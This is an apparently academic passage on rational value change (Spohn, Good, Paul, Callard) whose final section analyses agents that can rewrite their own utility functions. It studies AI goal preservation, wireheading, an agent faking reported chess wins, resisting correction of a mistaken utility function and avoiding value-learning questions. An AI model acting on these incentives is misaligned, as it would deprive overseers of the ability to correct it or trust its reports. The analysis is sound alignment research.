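| What happens to his credences | Probability | Payoff with the test | Payoff with ordinary forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the disease, or of the early train | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Certain of no disease, or of the late train | 0.25 | 2 | −4 |
| Still unsure | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
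| Average | | 1 | −1 |

Refusing the test and writing the times down each score 0. He should therefore take the test, which scores 1, and write the times down, because not doing so scores −1. Standard theory gives both answers without ranking any standpoints, because the person's present credences already distinguish accurate convictions from accidental ones. Those credences are part of the tree, so the two stories have different trees, and the pair does not show that anything is missing.

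### The brochure and the street hawkers

Spohn's other pair concerns basic values. One evening he reads a travel brochure and wants to book a holiday for €3,000. He can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or he can sleep on it, with a 0.5 chance that he will no longer want to go. In the second story, he is about to walk down a street of hawkers selling ornaments he thinks aren't worth even €5. He can ignore the hawkers, or he can listen to them, with a 0.5 chance that they will make him want to buy.

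In both stories, acting on his present preference scores 1 by his present values, and acting against it scores 0. Fixing the preference now therefore scores 1, and leaving it open scores 0.5. Yet Spohn thinks it reasonable to sleep on the holiday decision and to ignore the hawkers. He claims only that a decision theory should be able to make sense of someone who acts this way in both cases, and he doesn't regard either choice as objectively correct.

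His 1999 rule can do so. Suppose he ranks his standpoint tomorrow morning, whatever it turns out to be, above this evening's excitement. If he sleeps on it, he will do what he then thinks best, which scores 1. If he commits tonight, the booking scores 0.5, the average of the 1 and 0 it would get from the two morning standpoints he could have reached. With the hawkers, he ranks the changed standpoint as inferior, so he uses his present values. By those values, ignoring the hawkers wins by 1 to 0.5.

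These stories avoid the problem with the forgotten train time, since nothing in the tree makes the new preference accurate or inaccurate. A critic could add a fact that does. The brochure may have misled him about the hotel, and his doubts in the morning may be a sign of this, while the hawkers' patter is no evidence about the quality of their goods. If the tree included whether each purchase was worth the money, the two stories would have different trees, and present values would be enough to explain both choices. Spohn grants that finer descriptions may separate his examples, but expects that someone could then construct more sophisticated ones.

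Suppose he already knows exactly what the holiday would be like, and only his liking for it might change. The criticism no longer applies, but the case for sleeping on the decision is also weaker. It now rests only on the view that a preference formed in excitement is a poor guide, even when it involves no mistake about the facts. People who reject that view will see no reason to wait, but for the many who hold it, the example shows that a tree of credences and utilities leaves something out.

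### A preference for being reasonable

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, agree that the trees leave something out but propose a different remedy. They note that the trees assign utilities only to final outcomes, so they can't represent an agent's preference about what kind of agent to be along the way. In their view, the person in both stories wants not to be impulsive.

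They represent this with a conditional preference network, a list of preferences in which some depend on others. In the holiday story, the person prefers being reasonable to being unreasonable, and buying to not buying. If they are being reasonable and want to buy, they prefer waiting to deciding at once. In the hawkers story, they prefer not buying, and if they are being reasonable, they prefer not listening. Under this network, the best choice is therefore to wait in the holiday story and not to listen in the hawkers story. If the person wakes up no longer wanting the holiday, the model replaces that preference and keeps as many of the others as it can without inconsistency.

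The model gives the answers Spohn wanted, but only because the person's preferences for waiting and for not listening are in the list from the start. The network does not explain why a reasonable person should welcome one change and avoid the other. The wish to be reasonable is just another present preference, so the rule is non-reflective.

Spohn had already rejected the numerical version of this idea, a utility bonus for superior standpoints. Besides giving the example of the lucky idiot, he objected that a bonus matters only in proportion to the chance of reaching the standpoint, whereas an agent should judge by the better standpoint even if it never gets there. The network uses no numerical utilities, but it still allows trade-offs. Cadilhac and colleagues explain that an outcome that violates more preferences ranks below one that violates fewer, and that the preferences on which others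 depend have priority only when both outcomes violate the same number. Two minor preferences could therefore outweigh the wish to be reasonable.

Their model has the clear advantage of covering changes nobody foresaw. A person who prefers fish to soup may taste turmeric for the first time and then prefer soup whenever it contains turmeric. No earlier decision tree could have included this change, because the person didn't know turmeric existed. Spohn's formal theory likewise assumes that all the standpoints share one set of concepts.

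### What makes one standpoint a better judge

When standpoints differ in their beliefs, there is usually an independent reason to rank one above another, because a better-informed person is more likely to be right. But Spohn allows exceptions. Someone who reads a friend's diary learns a great deal, yet might think they had no right to the standpoint they gained. Spohn is unsure whether to treat that standpoint as inferior or to count the intrusion as a disadvantage of reading the diary.

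For basic values he offers only rough generalisations. People tend to think it an improvement when their tastes become more sophisticated, though sophistication can go too far and make them long for something simpler. They also approve of moving from lower virtues to higher ones. They tend to rank a change as unfavourable if someone else forces it on them, and as favourable if they started it or let it happen when they could have stopped it.

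The last of these criteria explains why people resent hidden advertising, and it would count against the government nudges and recommender systems discussed earlier. But it can't be sufficient, because a person who freely takes the pill that makes its takers glad has started the change themselves, and by this test their standpoint after taking it would be superior. The job raises the same difficulty, because accepting it would help to make the new values favourable, but the chooser needs to know whether they are favourable before deciding.

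Spohn takes people's rankings as given, much as decision theory usually takes their utilities as given, and works out what they should then do. He does not try to settle which rankings are correct. In *Reflective choice*, Spohn (2025) keeps this approach, describing the ranking as a subjective, second-order assessment of how favourable the changes are and arguing that sophisticated choice cannot replace it.

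He also suggests that the ranking could give Frankfurt's second-order desires a definite role in choice. If so, Watson's objection that a second-order desire is just one more desire applies here too. Someone might rank their future selves out of snobbery or habit, and the theory would treat that ranking as authoritative.

The ranking of standpoints could be derived from a ranking of outcomes. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, represents a person's ranking of possible preferences partly by an ideal preference over outcomes. If standpoints were ranked this way, one would be superior to the extent that it ranked outcomes as the person's present ideal does. This approach is clearer than leaving the ranking undefined, but it would give later values no authority beyond their agreement with that ideal.

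### Whether present values return

In Spohn's theory, the person choosing ranks standpoints from their current one, so a cruel person can use the ranking to dismiss a kinder later self, as they can with Pettigrew's weights. The models leave out past standpoints, which Spohn recognizes as a gap. He imagines being drunk and inclined to do one thing while faintly remembering that he had intended to do another, for a reason he can no longer recall. The earlier self was probably the better judge, but Spohn leaves open how the theory should account for it.

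The rule is still reflective in the sense defined at the start. The chooser's present values set which later selves may judge, and the scores of those selves then determine the choice. In the job example, suppose the chooser considers the new values incomparable with the old. If the later self would score the job at 5 instead of 9, staying scores higher, by 6 to 5, although nothing about the present self has changed.

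The favourable case is harder to keep separate from present values. Spohn comes close to Parfit's point that someone who thinks a change would reflect better judgement has in effect already made it. Under his proposed "law of rational utility change", someone who recognises that their standpoint is inferior should change their evaluations to match the better one. He says that seeing that one's evaluation should be different amounts to changing it. A person who knew that a better judge would score the job at 9 and staying at 5 would then have little reason to keep their own scores of 4 for the job and 6 for staying.

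To explain how insight alone could change someone's utilities, Spohn follows the philosopher Anna Kusser in distinguishing three things that decision theory groups together as utility: what people judge to be good, what moves them to act, and what satisfies them. Insight changes what people judge to be good, but it may not change what moves or satisfies them. Someone who realises that they eat out of frustration can think worse of the next snack and still want it just as much. A person can be convinced that opera is worth loving and still be bored by it.

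On this account, an agent that knows in detail what a superior standpoint would favour should already agree with it, and the change the agent still foresees is in its motives and enjoyment. Deferring to that standpoint can change the agent's judgement only where the agent does not yet know what the standpoint will favour. The agent must then average over the possibilities, as it does before a medical test whose result it cannot predict.

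## Learning what one values and acquiring different values

Some changes of value resemble learning the result of a test. People who think harder about what they want from work, or who try something new, often say that they found out what they care about. Other changes, such as when a drug creates a craving, replace one value with another. A person has an obvious reason to welcome discovering what they value, but needs a further reason to welcome having a value replaced.

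### The value of free information

Learning about facts is the simpler case. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Suppose again that, by the present values of the person in the job example, the new job is worth 7 if the team is friendly and 1 if it is not, and that the two cases are equally likely. Staying is worth 6. If the person chooses now, they stay and get 6. If they can meet the team first, they will take the job if the team is friendly and stay otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5. Meeting the team first is therefore worth 0.5.

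In general,

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ V(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × V(a | e)

Here e ranges over the things the agent might learn, and V(a | e) is the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because after learning, the agent can still pick the option it would have picked anyway. The two sides are equal if nothing the agent could learn would change its choice, as when staying is worth 8.

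Good assumed that the agent becomes certain of what it learns. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence. Other assumptions matter more. One is that looking does not affect whatever determines how well the options turn out, as it would if an employer withdrew the offer from anyone who asked to meet the team. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the conclusion as usually stated is clearly false, and examines what the proof presupposes. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, who may include many people unsure what they value.

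The theorem also assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same. Suppose the person can find out about the team only by working there for a week, and that by the end of the week they will want the job, and take it, whatever the team is like. By their present values, this is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. A sophisticated chooser would refuse the free week and would give up as much as 2 units to avoid it. The week provides the same information as the meeting, but once their values have changed, the person won't use it as their present self would.

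### Splitting an option into finer ones

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, November 2025) proves a counterpart of Good's theorem for values. The proof uses Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent can assign a credence and a utility to any description of an act, however detailed. Real agents start with coarse descriptions. An agent *refines* an act A by splitting it into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", using a distinction it had not considered before.

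In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and think they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. The option "divide the orange" covers several divisions, and one of them suits both people better than the division they had vaguely in mind.

Before refining, an agent doesn't know what distinction it will find or how it will score the two versions. The model gives it credences about the possible results. Each result consists of a utility for each version, u₁ and u₂, and a credence q that doing A would turn out to mean doing the first version. London and Mohseni then impose two conditions. The first is the *Refinement Reflection Principle*:

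U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

U₀(A) is the act's present utility, and E is the average over possible results, weighted by present credences. The agent may expect its score for A to change, but not to rise or fall on average. If it expected a rise, it should already be scoring A higher, much as van Fraassen's principle requires for beliefs. The second condition is that the agent gives some credence to the possibility that the two versions have different utilities.

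The theorem states that if both conditions hold and A is currently the agent's best option, refining A strictly increases the expected utility of the agent's best option. Suppose the person in the job example plans to stay but has never considered whether they would like to train new colleagues. They think it equally likely that they would or wouldn't. If they stayed without considering this, they would be as likely to end up training people as not, so q is ½.

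| What they find on reflection | Stay and train colleagues | Stay and don't | Average of the two | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They would like training people | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| They would dislike it | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Expected value | | | 6 | 7.5 |

The expected average is 6, which equals the present score for staying, so the first condition holds. But after reflecting, the person can choose the better version, which gives an expected utility of 7.5. The general proof also uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than a weighted average that gives some weight to both.

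Because refining lets the agent decide something it would otherwise have left open, this theorem guarantees a gain, whereas Good's guarantees only that information does no harm. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that someone who doesn't refine now never will. A person who stays and whose manager later asks them to train a colleague can reflect then, so reflecting first would gain them less than 1.5.

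Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement has the same cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the cost. With expected gains of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and a cost of 0.5, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 1.1.

Refining the options can sometimes remove a conflict between values. Someone who cares about both honesty and compassion may have to choose between telling a friend a painful truth and keeping quiet. If they distinguish different ways of telling the friend, they may find one that is both more honest and more compassionate than silence, and then they don't have to weigh one value against the other. Likewise, in the job example, if the person found a version of the new job that they would now score at 7 and their later self would score at 9, it would beat staying,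 which scores 6, whatever weights they gave to their present and future selves.

### Why replacing one's values is different

London and Mohseni say their model covers an agent who makes the commitments it already endorses more precise. They set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences. The Refinement Reflection Principle excludes many such changes, including the foreseen rise in the new job's score from 4 to 9.

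However, the principle does not exclude value changes in an unpredictable direction. Suppose a drug changes people's tastes at random, so that half of those who take it score "stay and train colleagues" at 10 and "stay and don't" at 2, and the other half do the reverse. Before taking it, someone has thought carefully about both options and scores each at 6. Each option's average score after the drug is still 6, so the person satisfies both conditions. The formula gives an expected gain of 4, because everyone who takes the drug ends up with an option they score at 10. But by the person's present values, both options are worth 6 whether or not they take the drug.

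The mathematics is therefore the same for a discovery and a random replacement. The theorem gives the present self a reason to refine only if that self regards the later scores as answering a question its own values leave open. Someone who wonders whether they would like training people may be asking what their existing wish to be useful implies in this case. Taking the drug wouldn't answer that question. When later scores do answer it, they count because they better estimate what present values favour, so the rule remains non-reflective.

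An older approach by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot makes a similar assumption. In the 1970s they treated an agent's utility as an unknown quantity about which the agent learns from evidence, which makes sense only if there is already something to find out. (Artificial agents that learn their values raise the further problem that some would protect the values they currently have.)

### Noticing different properties

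Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, explain a change of preference as a change in which properties of the options motivate a person. For example, someone who has had gallstones may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. In their model, each person has a fixed *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. Only some properties motivate the person at any time, and the person prefers the option whose combination of those properties ranks higher.

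Suppose cakes can be sweet, healthy, both or neither. A person's weighing relation ranks both sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Their preference between a cake that is only sweet and one that is only healthy depends on what motivates them at the time.

| Properties that motivate the person | Preferred cake |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Healthy |
| Health only | Healthy |
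| Sweetness only | Sweet |
| Neither | Indifferent |

Noticing a new consideration is close to learning something. Someone who chooses a cake by sweetness alone and then thinks of health will switch cakes, although their weighing relation has not changed. Their earlier self could endorse the switch, because it would have made the same choice if it had thought of health.

But the model treats someone who stops thinking about health in the same way. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and unpaid blood donation, which suggested that people who focus on a payment may stop thinking about the good they are doing. It would be strange to call that change a discovery. Noticing more isn't always an improvement either, since a car buyer might start to notice which cars will impress the neighbours. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain why a property motivates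 someone, and they take no view on which properties should. The model does not cover a person who comes to rank sweetness above health, because that person has changed the weighing relation.

### If wanting something is believing it good

If people wanted things only to the extent that they believed them good, every rational change in what they wanted would come with a change of belief, which could be correct or mistaken. The philosopher David Lewis stated a simple version of this view, the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*, in order to refute it:

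V(A) = P(Å)

V(A) is how much a rational person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Å is the claim that A is good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) sets out Lewis's simplest argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it must still hold after a person learns something, including A itself.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
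3. So learning A cannot change the person's credence that A is good. In symbols, P(Å | A) = P(Å).
4. But learning something else can break this equality.

To see why the fourth step holds, suppose A and Å are independent and each has a credence of ½. Each of the four combinations of truth and falsity then has a credence of ¼. If the person learns that at least one of A and Å is true, three combinations remain, each with a credence of ⅓. The credence in Å is now ⅔, but the credence in Å given A is still ½. So a person who learns by conditionalisation can't be sure of continuing to satisfy the thesis.

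Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the argument keeps the claim Å fixed while the person's credences change. If the meaning of "A is good" depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, the claim can change along with the credences, and the equation can still hold. Lewis thought this made the equation too easy to satisfy, since almost any degree of desire will match the credence in some claim. Hájek and Pettit reply that established theories of ethics already make "good" depend on the speaker in this way, including one on which "this is good" means "I approve of this".

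That reply preserves the link between wanting and believing, but it makes changes of value look less like discoveries. Suppose someone says that a child-free life is better and later, as a parent, says the opposite. If each statement describes the speaker's attitudes at the time, both can be true, and the parent hasn't discovered that the earlier self was wrong. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can still treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone formed theirs badly. A person who foresees a change could reason this way about a later self, but would still have to work out whether the earlier or the later self had gone wrong.

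Bradley and Stefánsson reject the second step instead. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news that it is true would be, and what a person already knows is not news to them. Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless think the simple thesis is false. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and you are 90 per cent sure it would be good to save Ann. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone. The thesis would then require a credence of 1.8 that saving both would be good, which is impossible.

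They conclude that goodness must come in degrees, and they defend a version of a proposal by John Broome:

V(A) = Σᵢ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i, so under the formula people should want A to the extent that they expect the world to be good if A is true. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula is consistent with Jeffrey's theory as long as the content of each Gᵢ can change when the person learns something. They also note that people with opposing views of value can accept it. If goodness does not depend on anyone's desires, someone whose values change may have discovered something. If goodness is the satisfaction of the person's own desires, new basic desires change what is good, and there was nothing to discover before the change. Because the formula is compatible with both views, it can't settle whether a change of values is a discovery.

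### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Some decisions are too small for the theory, such as choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes (Oxford University Press, 2021), where the shopper has nothing to deliberate about and just picks one. At the other extreme, people who are *opting*, in Ullmann-Margalit's term, knowingly make a choice that will transform them and that they can't undo, and the option they rejected continues to trouble them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she called such decisions "core-affecting", since they change the beliefs and desires that make people who they are.

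If a decision changed all of a person's values, the earlier self could approve of it only by standards that the later self would no longer share. But most big decisions leave some values unchanged. Someone who emigrates to keep their children safe will still care about the children's safety afterwards, so both selves can approve of the move for that reason. Approving of the move doesn't require approving of the new values that come with it, though, and the person may regard them as only an acceptable side effect.

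A person can know exactly what their new values will be and still disapprove of them. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He understands the later values well enough, but he rejects them because of his present ideals.

In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting and drifting. People drift when many small choices add up to a big one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love in a similar way. Smiling at someone new, or having coffee or dinner with them, changes little, but decades later the relationship has reshaped both people's lives. Because their values change along the way, a person may approve of each step by the values they hold at the time, even if they would not have approved of the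 whole change by the values they held when they first smiled.

### Transformative experiences

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, mainly discusses choices in which people can't know beforehand what the new life and values would be like. She defines a *transformative experience* as one that teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes what they most care about. Her invented example is becoming a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but no human can know what it is like, and the bite may have distorted the vampires' desires. Her main real example is having a first child. Many people want to decide by what their life as a parent would be like, but Paul argues that they can't know this beforehand.

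London and Mohseni's agent doesn't know what it will find either, but it has credences about how it might score each version. Some philosophers think prospective parents can form such credences too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that someone who chooses this way isn't choosing by what the experience is like, and that on a matter as personal as becoming a parent, people should rely on values they themselves have assigned.

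The box is also an easier case than parenthood, because looking inside does not change anyone's values. If looking changed people's tastes, their satisfaction would be weaker evidence that looking was a good choice, for the same reason as with the pill that makes people glad they took it.

An experience can meet one part of Paul's definition without the other. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit may teach people something without changing what they care about. Someone who likes sweet things finds out whether the fruit is sweet, and can endorse trying it because of a liking they already have. When core preferences change as well, the test from the first section is whether the new knowledge and the old values together would produce the new preference. Suppose a person has always valued close relationships and learns, as a parent, how close the relationship with their child is. The old values then explain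 the new preference, and the earlier self could endorse it as a discovery. But if the person also stops caring about their work, and nothing they have learned explains why, they have acquired different values.

People can't apply this test when they need it. Before the choice, a prospective parent lacks the knowledge it requires, and afterwards they have to remember or imagine how their old values would have responded to that knowledge. They may still have a good reason to go ahead. Paul has suggested elsewhere that people can choose such experiences to discover what the experiences are like and who they will become. This wish belongs to the present self, but it would support the choice whatever the new values turned out to be. The present self therefore has a reason to approve of the choice without endorsing the values that result.

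### Aspiration

According to a review of Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, writers on big decisions and transformative experiences assume that people make one decision to be changed, after which the change runs its course. Callard is interested in *aspiration*, her term for working towards a value over a long time. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class in order to love music for its own sake, but does not yet hear much in it. One side of the student's reason for attending already makes sense to them, but they will fully understand the other only once they have acquired the value. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*.

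Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that endorsement cannot give someone a new value, because people can endorse only what they already value. The student might conclude from their other values that they ought to value music, but they can reach this judgement without coming to care about music at all. If they then try to bring themselves into line with the judgement, Callard argues that they face a dilemma, which she adapts from Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the old ones, the student is only working out what they were already committed to, as in London and Mohseni's model. If it doesn't follow, the change is not the student's own doing.

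Callard's solution is that the later self sets the standard. The student tries to hear what a person who loved music would hear, and that person's values determine whether the attempt succeeds. She denies that this requires the future to affect the past. Present desires cause the student's efforts in the ordinary way, and the later self matters only for judging those efforts.

Aspirants seem to violate the Refinement Reflection Principle, because they expect to value something more than they do now and think of this change as learning. Spohn distinguishes what people judge good from what satisfies them, so one could reply that a student learning to appreciate music already judges it to be excellent and expects only to enjoy it more. This fits some students, but on Callard's account the student's grasp of the value is also incomplete, so they can't yet say what is so good about the music.

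The earlier self can therefore endorse the change only in part, based on a limited sense of the value and often on trust in people who know it better. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that this leaves Callard's aspirants with intellectual respect for what they are doing but no desire or reason to do it.

Trusting people who already have the value can also be a mistake. Someone joining a cult may feel that they are missing something and look up to the committed members they hope to resemble. If the later self sets the standard, a recruit who becomes a devoted member has succeeded. Callard's account therefore needs some other way to tell which later selves should set the standard.

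Aspirants have an advantage over someone with only a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire, because they can check their progress and stop. If the music student hears more in the same piece each month and can point to what they had missed, they have some evidence that there was something to learn. They have much less evidence if they have only become used to the sound. These checks are most useful early on, while the student still has most of their original values.

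## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

A music student can't simply decide to love music. Most people can change what they value only slowly and indirectly, for example by taking a job or having a child. A computer program that can edit its own code might be able to replace its utility function in a single step, so it could evaluate a change of values as a separate option.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would try to preserve their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue it too, so it has a reason to keep that goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of an AI that wants only to produce paperclips and wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. By the AI's own standard, the better goal is the one that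 would lead to more paperclips, which is normally its present one.

### Hibbard's proof

Omohundro's argument was informal, but Hibbard (2012) proved a version of the claim in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy it will follow from then on, picking the pair with the highest expected utility by its present utility function. Hibbard shows that this agent never switches to a different policy.

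The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switches policies after some history. It switches only for a strict improvement, so the new policy must do better than the old one after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, the old policy would have picked the best available pair of action and successor, so the new policy can't do better.

Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only if the change is a strict improvement, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. The constant rate matters because it rules out the reversals that Strotz studied. If Strotz's discounter could rewrite themselves on day 0, they would fix the day-0 weights permanently. They would be judging by present values alone, with foresight, and would still change the values they were going to have.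 An agent that always looks exactly three steps ahead has a similar reason to change its future values, because its later selves will care about steps that it now ignores.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues compared the realistic agent from the first section with two others. At each step, all three choose an action and the utility function they will have at the next, and they add up discounted scores:

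Σₖ γᵏ × u(hₖ)

Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, counting from 0, u gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it rewrites itself. The *realistic* agent differs only in predicting that a rewritten self will act on the new function. The *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the utility function it will have by then. (The name does not refer to pleasure. This agent wants to rate its situation highly at every later time.)

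Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything a score of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and that playing on scores 0.6 a step by the original function. Keeping the goal is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If the agent rewrites the goal, its current move still scores 0.6 by the original function, but it then has no reason to play well, and its later moves score 0.1 each. By that function, rewriting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5. By the new function, every step scores 1, so rewriting is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

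| Agent | Utility function it uses | Play it expects after a rewrite | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | The present one | As good as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Careless | 6 | 1.5 |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Makes no difference to the score | 6 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, while the realistic agent keeps it. The ignorant agent rates both options equally, so it may rewrite its goal by accident.

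### What the theorems establish

By Theorem 14, always switching to the "always 1" function is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, whatever else it does, since no step can score more than 1. As Everitt and colleagues define it, this agent doesn't predict how a rewrite will change its behavior, but they note that the result also holds for a version that does. Foresight doesn't prevent the switch because the agent already judges outcomes by the function it will have. Everitt and colleagues warn that a rewritten agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, though it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

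Theorem 15 shows that two policies have the same value for the ignorant agent if they differ only in how they modify the agent at some step. The theorem assumes that policies do not depend on past modifications. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself at any time, and may damage itself by doing so.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then at every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its current policy will choose as well by the original utility function as the first policy would have. An optimal policy won't hand over to a successor that would choose badly after some observation, because handing over to the first policy would be worth more. The successor it does choose is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute faster.

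Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's result because it holds however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard's result requires that the agent change itself only for a strict gain. Under that rule, even the ignorant agent would leave itself unchanged, because changing and staying the same tie at 6.

The theorem assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser and knows what each modification would do. It covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a successor might be disposed to act badly in others.

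The theorem also excludes cases in which others respond to an agent's goals, because modifications in the model never affect what the agent observes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists such cases as an exception to goal preservation. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. Suppose the captor would leave 1,000 paperclips intact if the agent obeyed and 10 if it refused. The paperclip goal would then favour its own replacement, just as present values favoured the well-paid job in the first section.

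The theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its own observations, either. The realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the agent's learned model of the world instead of by its observations. For example, he believes his dogs are resting in the kitchen although he can't see them, and he cares about the dogs themselves, so a comforting illusion wouldn't satisfy him. He shows that the remedy works in two simple examples, but has no general proof.

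Within these limits, the stable agent is the one with foresight and a non-reflective rule. It is a sophisticated chooser that can also fix its later self's values without giving anything up. An agent that defers completely to its future values is unstable because it can choose which values to defer to.

Under partial deference, the agent may keep its goal or rewrite it, depending on the weights. If the present function has weight w and the rewritten one has the rest, rewriting scores 1.5w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8.5w. This is more than the 6 for keeping the goal if w is below about 0.47, so an agent that used Pettigrew's average with equal weights would narrowly choose to keep its goal. But this result depends on the cap of 1 a step. If the agent could write a function that scored every step at 100, and took those numbers at face value, it would keep its goal only if the present function had a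 weight of more than 0.995. Pettigrew would ask for a common scale before accepting such numbers. An agent that followed Spohn's theory could ignore them by ranking the rewritten self as an inferior judge.

### What stability costs

A realistic agent will resist having a mistaken utility function corrected. If the chess player's designers had specified its utility function wrongly and wanted to replace it, the agent would judge the replacement by the faulty function. Everitt and colleagues mention two further problems. Agents need to try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are better, but common methods of making them do so lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove those methods. And if designers intend to change an agent's utility function as it learns what they want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop learning.

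An agent could have other goals that favour accepting correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation serves one goal, it need not serve an agent's goals taken together. The same applies to goal preservation. A chess player that also cared about being open to correction might let its designers change how it valued chess. But by Omohundro's reasoning, it would have a reason to protect its openness to correction.

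Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, looks at agents that learn their values from people. In his main example, "Cake or Death", taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 otherwise. Before acting, the agent can ask which is right and get a conclusive answer.

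By the agent's present, divided values, causing three deaths is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking one cake is worth 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, which gives an average score of 1. The agent therefore prefers not to ask.

This undervalues the answer. If the agent learns that cakes are right, one cake is worth 1, and if it learns that deaths are right, three deaths are worth 3. Scored by the values it will have, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5. Later values count here because, as the previous section explained, they answer a question that the agent's present values leave open.

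### Learners that steer what they learn

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 to build this kind of learning into the agent's decision rule. According to Hibbard, Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what it has observed. We can write the rule as

Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

Here h is a complete history, a is an act, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function if h is what happens. The agent seems to change its values as it learns. But the inner sum depends only on h, so we can define

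W(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

and W is a single utility function that never changes. The same thing happened with Pettigrew's formula when the weights were fixed. Dewey's agent is a non-reflective agent with W as its present utility function. It has no need to stop learning in order to protect W, because W already specifies how each answer should affect its choices. However, it would resist a change to W itself, for instance if its designers changed their minds about which evidence should count.

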